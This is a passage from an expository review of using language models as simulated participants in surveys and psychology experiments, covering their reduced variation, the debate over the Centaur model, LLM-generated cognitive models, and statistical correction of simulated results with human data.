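Researchers often run a simulation to decide how many people a real experiment needs. The answer depends on the standardised effect, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). For the usual goal of an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

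n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the standardised effect. Suppose a message raises support by 10 points on a 100-point scale and people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20. Then d is 0.5 and each group needs 64 people. If a simulation gets the 10-point effect exactly right but halves the standard deviation to 10, d doubles to 1 and the plan falls to 16 people per group. With so few people, the real experiment would have less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting the message's effect.

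Simulated participants tend to overstate effects, which compounds the error. If the simulation also doubles the effect to 20 points, d is 2 and the formula gives four people per group.

Because simulated answers vary too little, results based on them also look too certain. Halving the standard deviation halves the margin of error that statistical software reports, but the estimate is no closer to the truth. A researcher can shrink that margin further at almost no cost by simulating more people, but their answers come from the same model and have the same errors.

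Overstating the majority matters less for some uses. If a company only wants to know whether most professionals call the work UX, a sample that overstates the majority still gives the right answer. Suchecki and Florès consider synthetic respondents suitable for exploring the likely direction of a result, testing draft questionnaires and comparing broad segments of a population. The wrong segments in Chen and colleagues' study are a reason for caution about comparing segments.

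### Attempts to restore the variation

The simplest way to make simulated answers vary more is to raise the temperature, which makes the model pick unlikely tokens more often. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on a question and the model gives the two answers probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these to about 81 and 19 per cent. Reaching 60 to 40 would take a temperature of about 7, and commercial services typically allow no more than 1 or 2. A temperature that high would also turn a correct 95 to 5 split on another question into 60 to 40. In free-text answers, temperature affects every word, which is probably why GPT-4 wrote nonsense when Wang and colleagues raised it.

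Running each persona several times has similar limits. When Suchecki and Florès repeated their prompts, the variation between runs was only 12 per cent of the human variation that the persona left unexplained. Even a larger amount would be the wrong kind of variation. A real person who is unusually trusting for her age and education will tend to be so on several questions, but random draws made separately for each question produce a person who is trusting on one and suspicious on the next.

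Morris and colleagues tried adding voter records and known attitudes to their personas, having the model reason step by step, and switching to a more advanced model. None of these changes reliably improved accuracy across questions, and some estimates got worse. They explain that an ordinary regression estimates from data how strongly each characteristic is related to the answer, while a prompted model's weighting is a guess. Adding detail can therefore give the model more characteristics to overweight.

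When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential attributes from the personas, the variation explained by the persona fell by about half, which brought it closer to the human level. But the answers also became more concentrated, and the remaining attributes made up for only 14 to 19 per cent of what the withheld ones had contributed.

Researchers can also ask the model what percentage of people would give each answer, instead of asking for one answer at a time. In Chen and colleagues' study, which included a prompt of this kind, models reproduced population-level distributions reasonably well. The prompt did not make them better at predicting individuals, and they still gave the true answer a lower probability than simple statistical models did. A good overall distribution is enough to estimate a poll's headline figure, but not to find out who holds which view.

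Training a model on answer distributions addresses the problem more directly. Researchers give the model a question and a description of a population, then adjust the model until the probabilities it gives each answer approach the human percentages. If 60 per cent of a group said yes, the model gets its best score by giving yes a probability of 0.6. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models to match the answer distributions of whole countries. According to Chen and colleagues, this improved predictions for groups, but the models still struggled to generalise.

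Fine-tuning on individual answers has also widened the spread. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that Ahn and colleagues studied regained most of the human spread, but its averages became less accurate. Centaur's developers report that its simulated runs matched the range of human strategies in the two-step task, which is a more hopeful result if they are right. In all these cases the variation came from data on real people, which is hardest to get for the new questions and hard-to-reach groups that make simulation attractive.

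Maier and colleagues (2025), from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, tried to recover the variation without training. Models that have to choose a number from 1 to 5 often choose the same one repeatedly, so the researchers had simulated shoppers describe their reaction to a product in their own words. Software then compared each description with reference statements for the five ratings, which ranged from definitely not buying to definitely buying. The closer a description was in meaning to a rating's statement, the more probability that rating received. A lukewarm reaction might produce probabilities of 5, 15, 40, 30 and 10 per cent for the ratings from 1 to 5.

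The team tested the method on 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. According to Suchecki and Florès, the method ranked the products about 90 per cent as reliably as a repeat of the human survey would. Its distributions of ratings scored more than 0.85 for similarity to the human ones, where 1 means identical. As this measure is usually defined, the share of people at or above some rating could still be wrong by 15 percentage points at a score of 0.85.

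The method also creates some of the variation. If every simulated shopper wrote the same lukewarm sentence, the percentages above would still give the ratings a standard deviation of about one point. A realistic distribution is therefore weak evidence that simulated shoppers differ as real ones do. The ranking result is more informative, because the scoring step cannot order the products correctly unless the descriptions differ in the right way.

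Neither result shows that the method predicts sales. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* that the human data were answers to hypothetical questions, so the 90 per cent figure measures agreement with a survey, and that the study did not check what anyone bought.

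## Whether predicting choices explains a human mind

Psychology tries to explain choices as well as predict them, so a psychologist would want to know whether a simulator reached its answers as people do, even if it predicted every person's answer correctly. Critics of Centaur say that its success at prediction has little bearing on that question. Its defenders reply that every scientific model leaves things out, and that a good predictor can help researchers find better explanations.

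### Two routes to the same answer

Two children both say 56 when their teacher asks for 7 × 8. One remembers the answer from the times table and the other adds up seven eights. The teacher can't tell from the answers which child did which. But she could time them, because the child who adds takes longer over 7 × 8 than over 2 × 8. She could also ask for 7 × 23, which the first child never memorised.

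Cognitive scientists call two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. Weak equivalence doesn't establish strong equivalence, because different procedures can produce the same outputs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "ascription fallacy" to explain a machine's human-like output by the mechanisms that produce it in people.

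A mismatch between a model's answers and a person's is more informative than a match. If the two followed the same procedure in the same circumstances, their answers would differ only by random variation, so a clear disagreement shows that their procedures differ.

Some tasks need only the right output, as Namazova and colleagues argued with the example of AlphaFold. A company that wants to know which of two slogans people prefer does not need a theory of preference. But a simulator is most useful where there are no human answers to check it against. A teacher who knows that a child multiplies by repeated addition can expect her to solve 7 × 23 without having tested her on it. Similarly, knowing how a simulator works would give researchers a reason to trust it on an unfamiliar study. Without that knowledge, they have to rely on its record in similar studies and judge what counts as similar.

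### Where a different process shows in the answers

In *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*, Gao, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a game that measures how many steps ahead a player thinks. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19 and, if right, gets 39. Someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the game in 2012, and about three quarters of their students asked for 17, 18 or 19.

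The GPT, Claude and Llama models that Gao and colleagues tested mostly asked for 19 or 20. Nearly all the more advanced methods the researchers tried also failed to reproduce the human distribution. The failures had varied causes that were hard to predict, including the language of the prompt and the role it gave the model.

These models are now old, but a model that reasons better would not necessarily choose more like people, because it can reason too many steps ahead as well as too few. Perfectly rational players choose at random, with probabilities that make each amount they might request earn the same on average. Asking for 20 always earns 20. For 19 to earn the same on average, the other player must ask for 20 with a probability p such that 19 + 20p = 20, which makes p 5 per cent. The same calculation gives 10 per cent for 19, 15 per cent for 18, 20 per cent for 17 and 25 per cent for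 16, which leaves 25 per cent for 15. Such players would ask for 15 or 16 half of the time, but few of the students asked for either amount.

Schröder and colleagues found that people and models respond differently to small changes in wording. They started from moral scenarios like those on which GPT-3.5 had agreed closely with people in Dillion and colleagues' study. Changing "cats" to "rats" in a sentence about setting traps, for example, alters one letter but removes much of what people would object to. People's ratings changed with the meaning, while the models' ratings, including Centaur's, stayed much closer to those they had given the original wording.

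This suggests that the models judged a scenario partly by its resemblance to familiar text. Schröder and colleagues chose the changes to expose that weakness, so their results don't show how often it would spoil an ordinary study. But they also found that different models gave very different answers to the new scenarios. At most one of those sets can match the human answers, and a researcher without human data would not know which, if any, did.

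Bowers, Puebla and colleagues object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that Centaur has not faced severe tests, which a model would probably fail unless it worked as people do. They ran some themselves. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a repost of a news story from *Science*, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people commonly remember about seven. In a test of reaction time, the researchers could prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond, less time than a nerve signal takes to travel from the eye to the hand.

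A language model can consult every earlier word in its prompt, so it can easily repeat 256 digits. Bowers and colleagues conclude that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind. The memory result also counts against Centaur as a pure predictor, because a good reader of a story about someone who hears 256 digits would predict that the person forgets most of them. Many of Centaur's other oddities could be excused on the grounds that it only predicts how a story about a participant continues.

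The reaction times are weaker evidence. Psych-101 records a response time as a number in the text, as in "press X in 753.0ms", and Centaur predicts that number as it predicts any other token, so an absurd instruction can produce an absurd number. Both published figures are also extremes that the researchers managed to elicit, so they show that Centaur can fail but not how often it does so in ordinary use. They matter most to someone who wants to study memory or speed, because Centaur doesn't reproduce human limits on either.

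### Behaviour without cognition

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that better prediction will not turn Centaur into a theory of the mind, because Centaur is heading towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". They point out that Binz and colleagues did not compare Centaur with any cognitive architectures, such as ACT-R and Soar, which are computer programs that specify how memory, attention and learning work together. Some of these critics work on such architectures.

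Orr and colleagues' main complaint is that Centaur proposes no mechanism. A theory of cognition specifies parts and what each part does, so it can rule out some patterns of behavior. No serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or long lists to be recalled better than short ones. Orr and colleagues say that Centaur could reproduce either result if trained on suitable data, because its method can learn almost any regular pattern.

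This criticism is fair of the training method but less so of the finished model, which makes definite predictions. Some of them have been wrong, as Centaur's errors in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test showed. It is harder to know what to learn from such a failure. When prospect theory mispredicts a gamble, a psychologist can ask whether its account of losses or of probabilities is wrong. A wrong prediction from Centaur could come from the training data, the fine-tuning, the design of the network or any of its 70 billion parameters. Orr and colleagues used the phrase "not even wrong" in their title because such errors don't refute any particular claim.

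They also note that Centaur has 7,000 times as many parameters as there are choices in Psych-101, and think it unsurprising that so large a model captures the regularities in the data. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because fine-tuning adjusted only 0.15 per cent as many parameters, or about ten per choice. Centaur's developers also tested it on people whose choices were not in the training data. Those tests rule out simple memorisation of the training choices, but not the more general point that size makes a good fit less surprising.

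Another objection is that Centaur and people may not have done the same experiments. In a go/no-go task, a person watches colours appear on a screen, presses a key for one colour and holds back for the other. Holding back is hard because pressing the key has become almost automatic. Centaur instead reads lines such as "You see colour1 and press nothing". Orr and colleagues point out that nobody has given the text version to people, so nobody knows whether they would behave the same way or use the same mental processes.

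A researcher could test this objection by running text versions of several Psych-101 experiments with new participants. The objection is strongest for tasks that depend on seeing and moving quickly, and weak for choices between gambles, where the original participants also read the amounts and the odds.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as learning. Allen Newell, a founder of cognitive science, drew up 12 criteria for a theory of the whole mind, such as learning from the environment and working in real time. Centaur's developers said it was the first model to satisfy most of them. Orr and colleagues judged that the finished model met three, partly because its parameters no longer change. Centaur does adjust its predictions within a session, after each result it reads. But it keeps nothing when the session ends, while a person who returns a week later may have improved with practice.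 Experiments with several sessions per person would therefore test a difference that single sessions can't reveal.

### A score for cognitive plausibility

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to measure the gap between behaviour and mechanism by scoring Centaur on the two-step task, the game with the spaceships. Their overall score combines three parts, each rated from 0 to 1.

| Part of the score | Weight | Centaur |
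|---|---|---|
| Uses the mechanisms that theories of the task propose | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Covers many kinds of ability | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Matches human performance | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Overall | | 0.42 |

For the first part, they drew four requirements from theories of how people learn. Centaur met only one, keeping information available between a choice and its outcome. It failed the requirement for a limited memory. It also failed the two most heavily weighted requirements, updating its estimates through a lasting internal change after each reward, and working out each spaceship's value from its odds of landing on each planet and what each planet is worth. When they varied the weights by 30 per cent, the overall score ranged from 0.32 to 0.51.

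The exact score means little. Half of the marks for range of ability go to sensing and moving, and some of the rest go to vision, so a text-only model can get at most 0.37. The accuracy formula deducts marks for any difference from the score of a standard learning model, so Centaur lost marks for predicting people better than that model did (0.51 against 0.58, where lower is better). The requirements come from the leading theory of the task. If that theory is wrong about how people learn, a low score shows only that Centaur differs from the theory.

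Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that human-like predictions are easy to get without any training on psychology experiments. They gave five general-purpose models a description of the two-step task and a file to consult, then compared 300 of the models' decisions with human ones. The best model, Llama 4 Maverick, had a negative log-likelihood of 0.54, compared with Centaur's published 0.51 on the version with magic carpets. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.095), but with so few decisions, this is weak evidence that the two models are equally good.

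A more serious flaw in the test is that the file listed which choices would yield treasure on each trial, and the instructions told the models to base their choices on it. People in the experiment had to learn by trial and error which choices yielded treasure. When the researchers removed the current trial's rewards from the file, the scores of the two models they re-tested worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, about the level of random guessing. The close match with Centaur therefore depended on information that no participant had.

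Their brain-imaging comparison has a similar weakness. They showed the models an example of activity levels in 14 brain regions and asked them to generate levels for every decision. The generated levels correlated with real scans at up to 0.93, but the researchers acknowledge that the models may have partly repeated the pattern in the example. This shows that one kind of correlation with brain activity is easy to obtain, but it is less informative about Centaur's own brain-imaging result, which came from a different method.

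Da Pelo and colleagues make a better point about response times. Centaur's developers had used the uncertainty in its predictions to estimate how long people took to respond. That uncertainty is calculated from the predicted choices, so it contains no separate information about how long any mental step lasts. It may still help predict when people will hesitate, but it can't show that the same decisions are hard for Centaur.

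### One task or 160?

Centaur's developers stress that a single model predicts behaviour in many kinds of experiment. In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), Orr and colleagues deny that these are different tasks for the model. They imagine a demon that can describe any task perfectly, including the procedure that the participant uses to do it. In every Centaur experiment, the demon would see the model read some text, produce a token, add it to the text and start again, so it would judge all 160 experiments to be the same task. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur isn't domain-general, because a domain-general model must do well on tasks with different structures.

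The conclusion depends heavily on how closely the demon looks. In most of these experiments, a human participant repeatedly looks at a screen and presses a key, and nobody concludes that gambling and remembering are the same task for people. Orr and colleagues could reply that people use different mental procedures for the two. But Centaur may also carry out different calculations for different experiments inside the loop that the demon describes. A thought experiment can't settle this, but researchers could check by disabling parts of the model and seeing whether its predictions about memory get worse while its predictions about gambling stay accurate.

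The argument is more useful as a warning about scope. Centaur can predict only the patterns of behaviour that remain when an experiment is put into words, however many experiments it is trained on.

### Bodies, childhoods and stakes

Critics often point out that people, unlike language models, have bodies, grow up, forget things, stand to gain or lose from what they do, and live among other people. These differences are real, but two systems that came about differently can still give the same answers. A difference is most useful to a researcher when it implies something that an experiment can measure.

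| Difference | What it implies for an experiment |
|---|---|
| Limited memory | People recall less of a long list, and they plan less when they have to hold something else in mind |
| A body | Tiredness and the speed of nerves and muscles affect responses even when the instructions stay the same |
| Growing up | Children of different ages make different mistakes |
| Stakes | Real payment can change a choice, while a model can respond only to a description of payment |
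| Social life | People may answer differently depending on who is asking and who will find out |

The clearest predictions concern memory. Da Pelo and colleagues cite earlier work on the two-step task in which people relied less on planning and more on habit when they had to remember other things at the same time. A researcher could add the same burden to Centaur's prompt and see whether its choices shift in the same way. They might shift even if Centaur stores the information perfectly. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* explains that memory limits can also arise when pieces of information interfere with one another during a task such as repeating digits backwards, and this might happen in a language model too.

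The predictions about stakes and social life are less certain. The training text describes how people behave when money or reputation is at risk, so a model with nothing to lose might still reproduce the effect of a large payment. Growing up matters greatly to a theory of how people acquire their abilities, but a model's lack of a childhood doesn't by itself imply that it will get an adult's survey answer wrong. Lacking a body matters least for a written opinion poll, and most for experiments on movement or perception that a text-only model can't take part in anyway.

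Crockett and Messeri (2025), in *AI surrogates and illusions of generalizability in cognitive science*, are more concerned about how simulated participants would affect the field. They expect simulation to worsen psychology's reliance on narrow samples, which supporters hope it will correct by letting psychologists study more kinds of people in more settings. They warn that simulated participants could entrench the practices that keep psychology narrow, while leading researchers to believe that their findings apply more widely than they do.

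Centaur, for example, covers 160 experiments that had public data and could be described in words, mostly with WEIRD participants. A researcher who relies on Centaur will find it easiest to study more tasks of that kind, and a thousand successful simulations will look like broad support for a theory. The computational neuroscientist Federico Adolfi told *Science* that 160 experiments are "a grain of sand in the infinite pool of cognition", as Kritik Bakis reports.

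This forecast about how scientists will behave could be wrong. A laboratory that saves money by testing drafts on a simulator could spend it on fieldwork with people psychologists rarely study. Psychology also relied on undergraduates and simple laboratory tasks long before language models existed. But funders and journals would have to reward the harder work, and cheap simulated results give them another reason not to.

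### What a predictor can contribute

The most direct defence of models like Centaur is that no model copies its subject completely. Da Pelo and colleagues themselves quote a joke by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one. A model is useful because it leaves things out. The standard learning models in psychology also leave out bodies and childhoods, and psychologists don't reject them for that reason.

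The comparison is limited because psychologists who write a learning model know what they have left out and can explain why, whereas nobody knows which features of human thinking, if any, Centaur's network has captured.

Binz accepts part of the criticism. When The New York Times (2025) asked whether Centaur pointed to a new theory of the mind, he answered that it "doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box". He hopes it can serve as a benchmark for new theories. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told the newspaper that the goal is understanding, not prediction. In Centaur's case study with the expert ratings, prediction led to understanding only because people worked out why a simple theory had failed to predict choices that Centaur predicted.

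Frank and Goodman (2026) make a more ambitious case in *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence*. They point out that recent AI models can take in much the same stimuli as people. A researcher who wants a prediction from prospect theory must first convert a problem into amounts and probabilities, and decide how to treat a vague phrase such as "a good chance". A language model can be given the problem in the same words the participant read. Researchers can therefore use new material to test the model as a hypothesis about people, without first deciding which features of that material matter.

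Frank and Goodman's conditions are that researchers train such models on an amount of data comparable to what a human receives and evaluate them with careful experimental probes. Centaur doesn't meet the first, because its Llama base was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Its success therefore can't show that a human-sized amount of experience can be enough for learning to reason, which would be informative about people. The rewording of moral scenarios and the digit-memory test are good examples of suitable probes, and Centaur did badly on both.

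Researchers can also experiment on an artificial network in ways they could never experiment on a person. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, acknowledges that nobody built these systems to explain the brain, but proposes using them as biologists use fruit flies or mice. A scientist can alter one part, retrain the system on different data and observe what changes. The results are facts about the network, and become evidence about people only if they lead to a prediction that holds up in a human experiment.

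### Having a language model write the theory

Researchers can avoid the question of whether a language model thinks like a person by using it as a theorist instead of a participant. Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, built a system called GeCCo to do this. They give a language model an experiment's instructions, some participants' data and a template for a short computer program. The language model proposes several cognitive models written as programs. GeCCo fits each one to human choices, checks how well it predicts data it wasn't fitted to, and reports the results to the language model, which then proposes improvements.

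A language model might start from the Rescorla–Wagner model, which applies the same learning rate to every reward, and generate a version with a higher rate for rewards that beat expectations than for those that fall short. Anyone can read the new rule, see that it describes a person who learns more from good news than from bad, and design an experiment to test it. The test is valid whether or not the language model itself learns that way.

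Rmus and colleagues tried GeCCo on decision-making, learning, planning and memory, using three open language models (Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1). *Generating Computational Cognitive Models* (2025) reports that the generated programs matched or outperformed the best models from the scientific literature on all four human datasets. Another advantage, according to *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), is that the system can search far beyond the small set of formulas psychologists usually write. A related project, *Modeling individual differences in learning and memory using large language models*, has the language model write a separate cognitive model for each participant.

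A program can predict a person's choices well and still be psychologically implausible. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) point out that a generated program might use outcomes the person had not yet seen. For example, a program with access to the whole session could use the reward on trial 10 to infer which machine the person chose on that trial. Their system, DisCo, guards against this by corrupting the later data and rejecting any program whose earlier predictions change.

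DisCo also removes parameters whose separate effects can't be estimated from the data. For example, a learning model might multiply every reward by one number, ρ, and use another, β, to set how strongly values affect choices. If all values start at zero, only the product βρ affects the predictions. The model then makes the same predictions for a person with ρ = 2 and β = 3 as for one with ρ = 3 and β = 2. The value of ρ is therefore arbitrary, and a psychologist would be wrong to interpret it as love of money.

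Kwon and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B to generate 200 programs in each run and tested the best one on new participants. They scored it with the Bayesian information criterion. Like the AIC, this criterion penalises extra parameters, and lower scores are better.

| Task | Standard model | DisCo, no established model to start from | DisCo, starting from the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task | 255.2 | 240.5 | 221.3 |
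| Reversal learning | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Recognising words seen earlier | 61.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

The generated models had better average scores than the standard models on every task. But the standard models were fairly simple, and Kwon and colleagues had further simplified the ones for the two-step task. Starting from the established theory improved results on the two-step task but worsened them on the other two. This fits the worry that existing theories can keep researchers from finding better ones, although three tasks are too few to show when that happens. When Kwon and colleagues switched off the check for invalid programs, the resulting models tended to break the rules, and their parameters were less consistently related to separate measures of people's cognition.

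Two readable programs can fit the same choices equally well, so these methods don't by themselves show how people make those choices. They do make the question easier to study, because a psychologist can look for an experiment in which the two programs predict different choices and then run it with people.

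## How human data can check and correct simulated answers

Researchers who use a language model in place of human participants still need human answers to tell a good simulation from a bad one. Small choices about how to run the model can change the result a great deal.

### The same study with different settings

One such choice is the order of the facts in a persona prompt. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer 30 policy questions as each of 200 real respondents from a large 2021 survey of Americans' political attitudes. They ran the simulation 100 times, giving the model the same demographic and ideological facts in a new random order each time.

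On 13 of the 30 questions, the highest and lowest estimates of public support were at least 10 percentage points apart. Support for limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21 to 41 per cent. Support for joining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, ranged from 44 to 58 per cent, so the simulated public was in favour in some runs and against in others.

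Most runs were closer together than these extremes, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 4.0 points. Shor and colleagues report no runs with a fixed order, so some of the variation may come from random token sampling. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also an old model, and newer ones may vary less. But a researcher would normally use a single order and would not know where in the range the result fell.

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 people under each of 252 combinations of settings, all of which a researcher could defend. The combinations differed in the model (one of nine, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini), its temperature or level of reasoning effort, how much demographic information it received, and whether it saw the questions all together, one questionnaire at a time or one by one. The 85 people had completed two short questionnaires, one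 on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings about Black and white Americans.

Among the real people, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. A researcher could therefore have concluded that the two attitudes are strongly positively related, unrelated or negatively related. With one set of choices, GPT-3.5 produced a correlation of 0.24, very close to the human figure. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the correlation to −0.18, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced it to 0.00.

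The combinations of settings that ranked people more accurately on the first questionnaire tended to be less accurate on the correlation between the two questionnaires. A researcher who picks the settings that rank people best may therefore get worse estimates of how attitudes are related.

Cummins checked whether human samples vary as much as the simulations by repeatedly splitting the 85 people in half and using the correlation in one half to predict the other. The median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the simulations. This standard was easy to meet, because about 42 people are too few to estimate a correlation well. The combination that was most often more accurate than the human half gave the model no demographic information, so it was not simulating those particular people.

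The same problem affects published work. Cummins used 66 alternative combinations to re-run the third study by Argyle and colleagues, which had compared how survey answers relate to one another in human and simulated data. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from a weak 0.23 to a strong 0.84.

Repeating a simulation with the same settings doesn't reveal whether it is right. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues ran a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with human samples and with 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog's summary of their paper, reports scores for how consistently each method reproduced its own results from wave to wave. Asking a model for a whole batch of respondents in one prompt scored 0.59. Creating diverse personas and then expanding them into a larger sample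 scored 0.86, almost the same as the human samples' 0.87.

Agreement with the human answers improved much less, averaging below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions. A simulated result can replicate because the same model makes the same errors each week, even though researchers usually treat a result that replicates as more likely to be true.

### Looking right is not enough

Researchers can use human data to deal with these errors in two ways, which Hullman and colleagues call heuristic validation and statistical calibration. In heuristic validation, a researcher shows that simulated answers resemble human ones in some known studies, then treats the two as interchangeable in a related study. In statistical calibration, the researcher collects human answers in the new study itself and uses them to correct the simulated result.

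Most of the evidence in this field is heuristic, such as correlations between simulated and published effects and tests of whether readers can tell simulated answers from human ones. Such evidence can justify using a simulation to decide what to study next, but not to draw conclusions about people in a new study, because nothing guarantees that the model's errors there will be small or harmless.

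Small errors can greatly distort results if they are related to something the researcher is studying. For example, a model that slightly overstates one party's answers and understates the other's can get the overall average right but the gap between the parties wrong. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90 per cent of cases correctly. A regression using those labels was still off by about 30 per cent, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

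To safely replace human answers with simulated ones, a researcher would have to show that the model had not trained on the relevant material and that its errors would not distort the quantity being estimated. Hullman and colleagues point out that anyone who could be confident about the effect of the errors would no longer need the simulation.

A careful version of the heuristic approach can support a narrower conclusion. Manning and Horton first defined a complete set of scenarios, such as every version of a game with different numbers of players and amounts of money. They drew scenarios at random, used some to find the best prompts and tested those prompts on the rest. This gives a fair estimate of the model's accuracy across the whole set, even if the model had memorised some of the scenarios. It also prevents researchers from choosing the settings that look best on the test data, the danger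 Cummins describes. The estimate does not cover games outside the set.

### The basic correction

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of adults support a policy. She simulates 10,000 adults, and 62 per cent of them say yes. She also asks 400 real people, whom she has picked at random from the same population, and simulates each of those people too. Of the real people, 55 per cent say yes, compared with 61 per cent of their simulations. The model has overstated support by 6 points among people whose answers she knows, so she takes 6 points off the large simulated sample:

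estimate = simulated average + (human average − simulated average for the same people)

estimate = 0.62 + (0.55 − 0.61) = 0.56

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Putting the same numbers in a different order shows why it works:

estimate = 0.55 + (0.62 − 0.61) = 0.56

The calculation now starts from the human average. The model predicts slightly less support among these 400 people than in the population as a whole, which suggests that the researcher happened to pick a slightly unfavourable group, so she adds a point. Both groups come from the same population, so over many repetitions of the study their simulated averages would be equal and the adjustment would average zero. Since the human average is right on average, the model can't bias the estimate, however wrong its answers are.

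This also protects the estimate from some of the arbitrary choices that Cummins studied. If a different prompt raised both simulated averages by 10 points, to 0.72 and 0.71, the estimate would still be 0.56. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) found in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* that even a small number of human answers could reduce the biases from the choice of model or prompt.

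The correction works for experiments too. Suppose a message shifts opinion by 8 points in a large simulated sample. In a smaller experiment with real people, it shifts opinion by 3 points, while simulations of those same people shift by 7. The corrected effect is 8 + (3 − 7) = 4 points. Simulations usually exaggerate effects, and this method corrects for that without researchers having to know the size of the exaggeration in advance.

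### How many people the simulations are worth

A poor model can't bias the estimate but can make it less precise. Researchers therefore multiply the adjustment by a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average − simulated average for the same people)

A weight of 1 gives the basic correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. If the researcher runs so many simulations that their average hardly varies, the variance of the estimate is

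variance = (σₕ² − 2λρσₕσₛ + λ²σₛ²) / n

Here n is the number of real people, σₕ and σₛ are the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers, and ρ is the correlation between people's answers and those of their own simulations. The variance is smallest when λ = ρσₕ/σₛ. Substituting that weight gives

variance = (1 − ρ²) × σₕ² / n

Without the model, the variance would be σₕ²/n. Adding simulations therefore makes an estimate from n people as precise as one from n / (1 − ρ²) people alone. At a correlation of 0.2, 400 people give the precision of 400 / 0.96, or about 417. At 0.7, they give the precision of 400 / 0.51, or about 784.

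The table compares the best weight with a weight of 1, assuming that simulated answers vary as much as human ones.

| Correlation between people and their simulations | What 400 people are worth with a weight of 1 | What 400 people are worth with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 250 | 417 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 533 |
| 0.7 | 667 | 784 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 2,105 |

If the weight is 1 and the correlation is below 0.5, the researcher would do better to ignore the model. The best weight avoids this loss because it is smaller when the model predicts people poorly. But the gain is small at the correlations researchers have often found. For example, the Columbia digital twins' answers had an average correlation of about 0.2 with those of the people they represented.

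Adding more simulated respondents soon helps very little. If simulated and human answers have a correlation of 0.7, combining 400 people with 10,000 simulated respondents gives as much precision as 756 people would alone. Another million simulated respondents could add the equivalent of only 28 more people. To gain more than that, the researcher needs more human respondents or a model that predicts individuals' answers better.

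The correction also gives a more realistic margin of error. A researcher who analysed only the 10,000 simulated answers would report 62 per cent support, give or take 1 point. The 400 people alone give 55 per cent, give or take about 5. Combining the two sources, with a correlation of 0.7 between human and simulated answers, gives about 56 per cent, give or take 3.5. The uncorrected result has the smallest margin of error, but its range of 61 to 63 per cent excludes the combined estimate, which is the best of the three.

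### What the correction assumes

The most important assumption is that the real people and the simulated ones represent the same population. If the 400 people were all students, the correction would measure the model's error for students, which might differ a lot from its error for pensioners. Researchers can reweight the human sample to match the population if they know how the two differ. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Guerdan and colleagues that combines reweighting with a model of the answers and remains valid if either the weights or the model is correct.

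The language model must also not have been trained on the human answers used to correct it. If it had memorised the answers of the 400 people in the example, its simulations of those people would also give 55 per cent. The apparent error would then be zero, and the basic correction would leave the estimate at the wrong figure of 62 per cent. A researcher who fine-tunes a model on some human answers therefore needs different answers for the correction.

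The guarantee also holds only on average and in reasonably large samples. In any one study, the 400 people may be unusual in a way the model does not predict. A researcher who tries many prompts and reports the corrected estimate she likes best can still mislead herself, though by much less than with uncorrected answers.

Correcting an average leaves individual answers unchanged. Taking 6 points off overall support doesn't identify which simulated supporters should have been opponents. It may not fix the average within a small group either. If only 12 of the 400 people are farmers, the researcher has only 12 answers to measure the model's error for farmers.

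Some methods estimate the error separately for different kinds of people. Ludwig and colleagues, whose work Hullman and colleagues summarise, fit a statistical model of the error and subtract the predicted error from each simulated answer. If the language model overstates support by 10 points among young people and understates it by 2 among old people, the correction lowers the estimate for young people by about 10 points and raises the estimate for old people by about 2. The method also assumes that the researcher has enough human data to learn the pattern of errors accurately.

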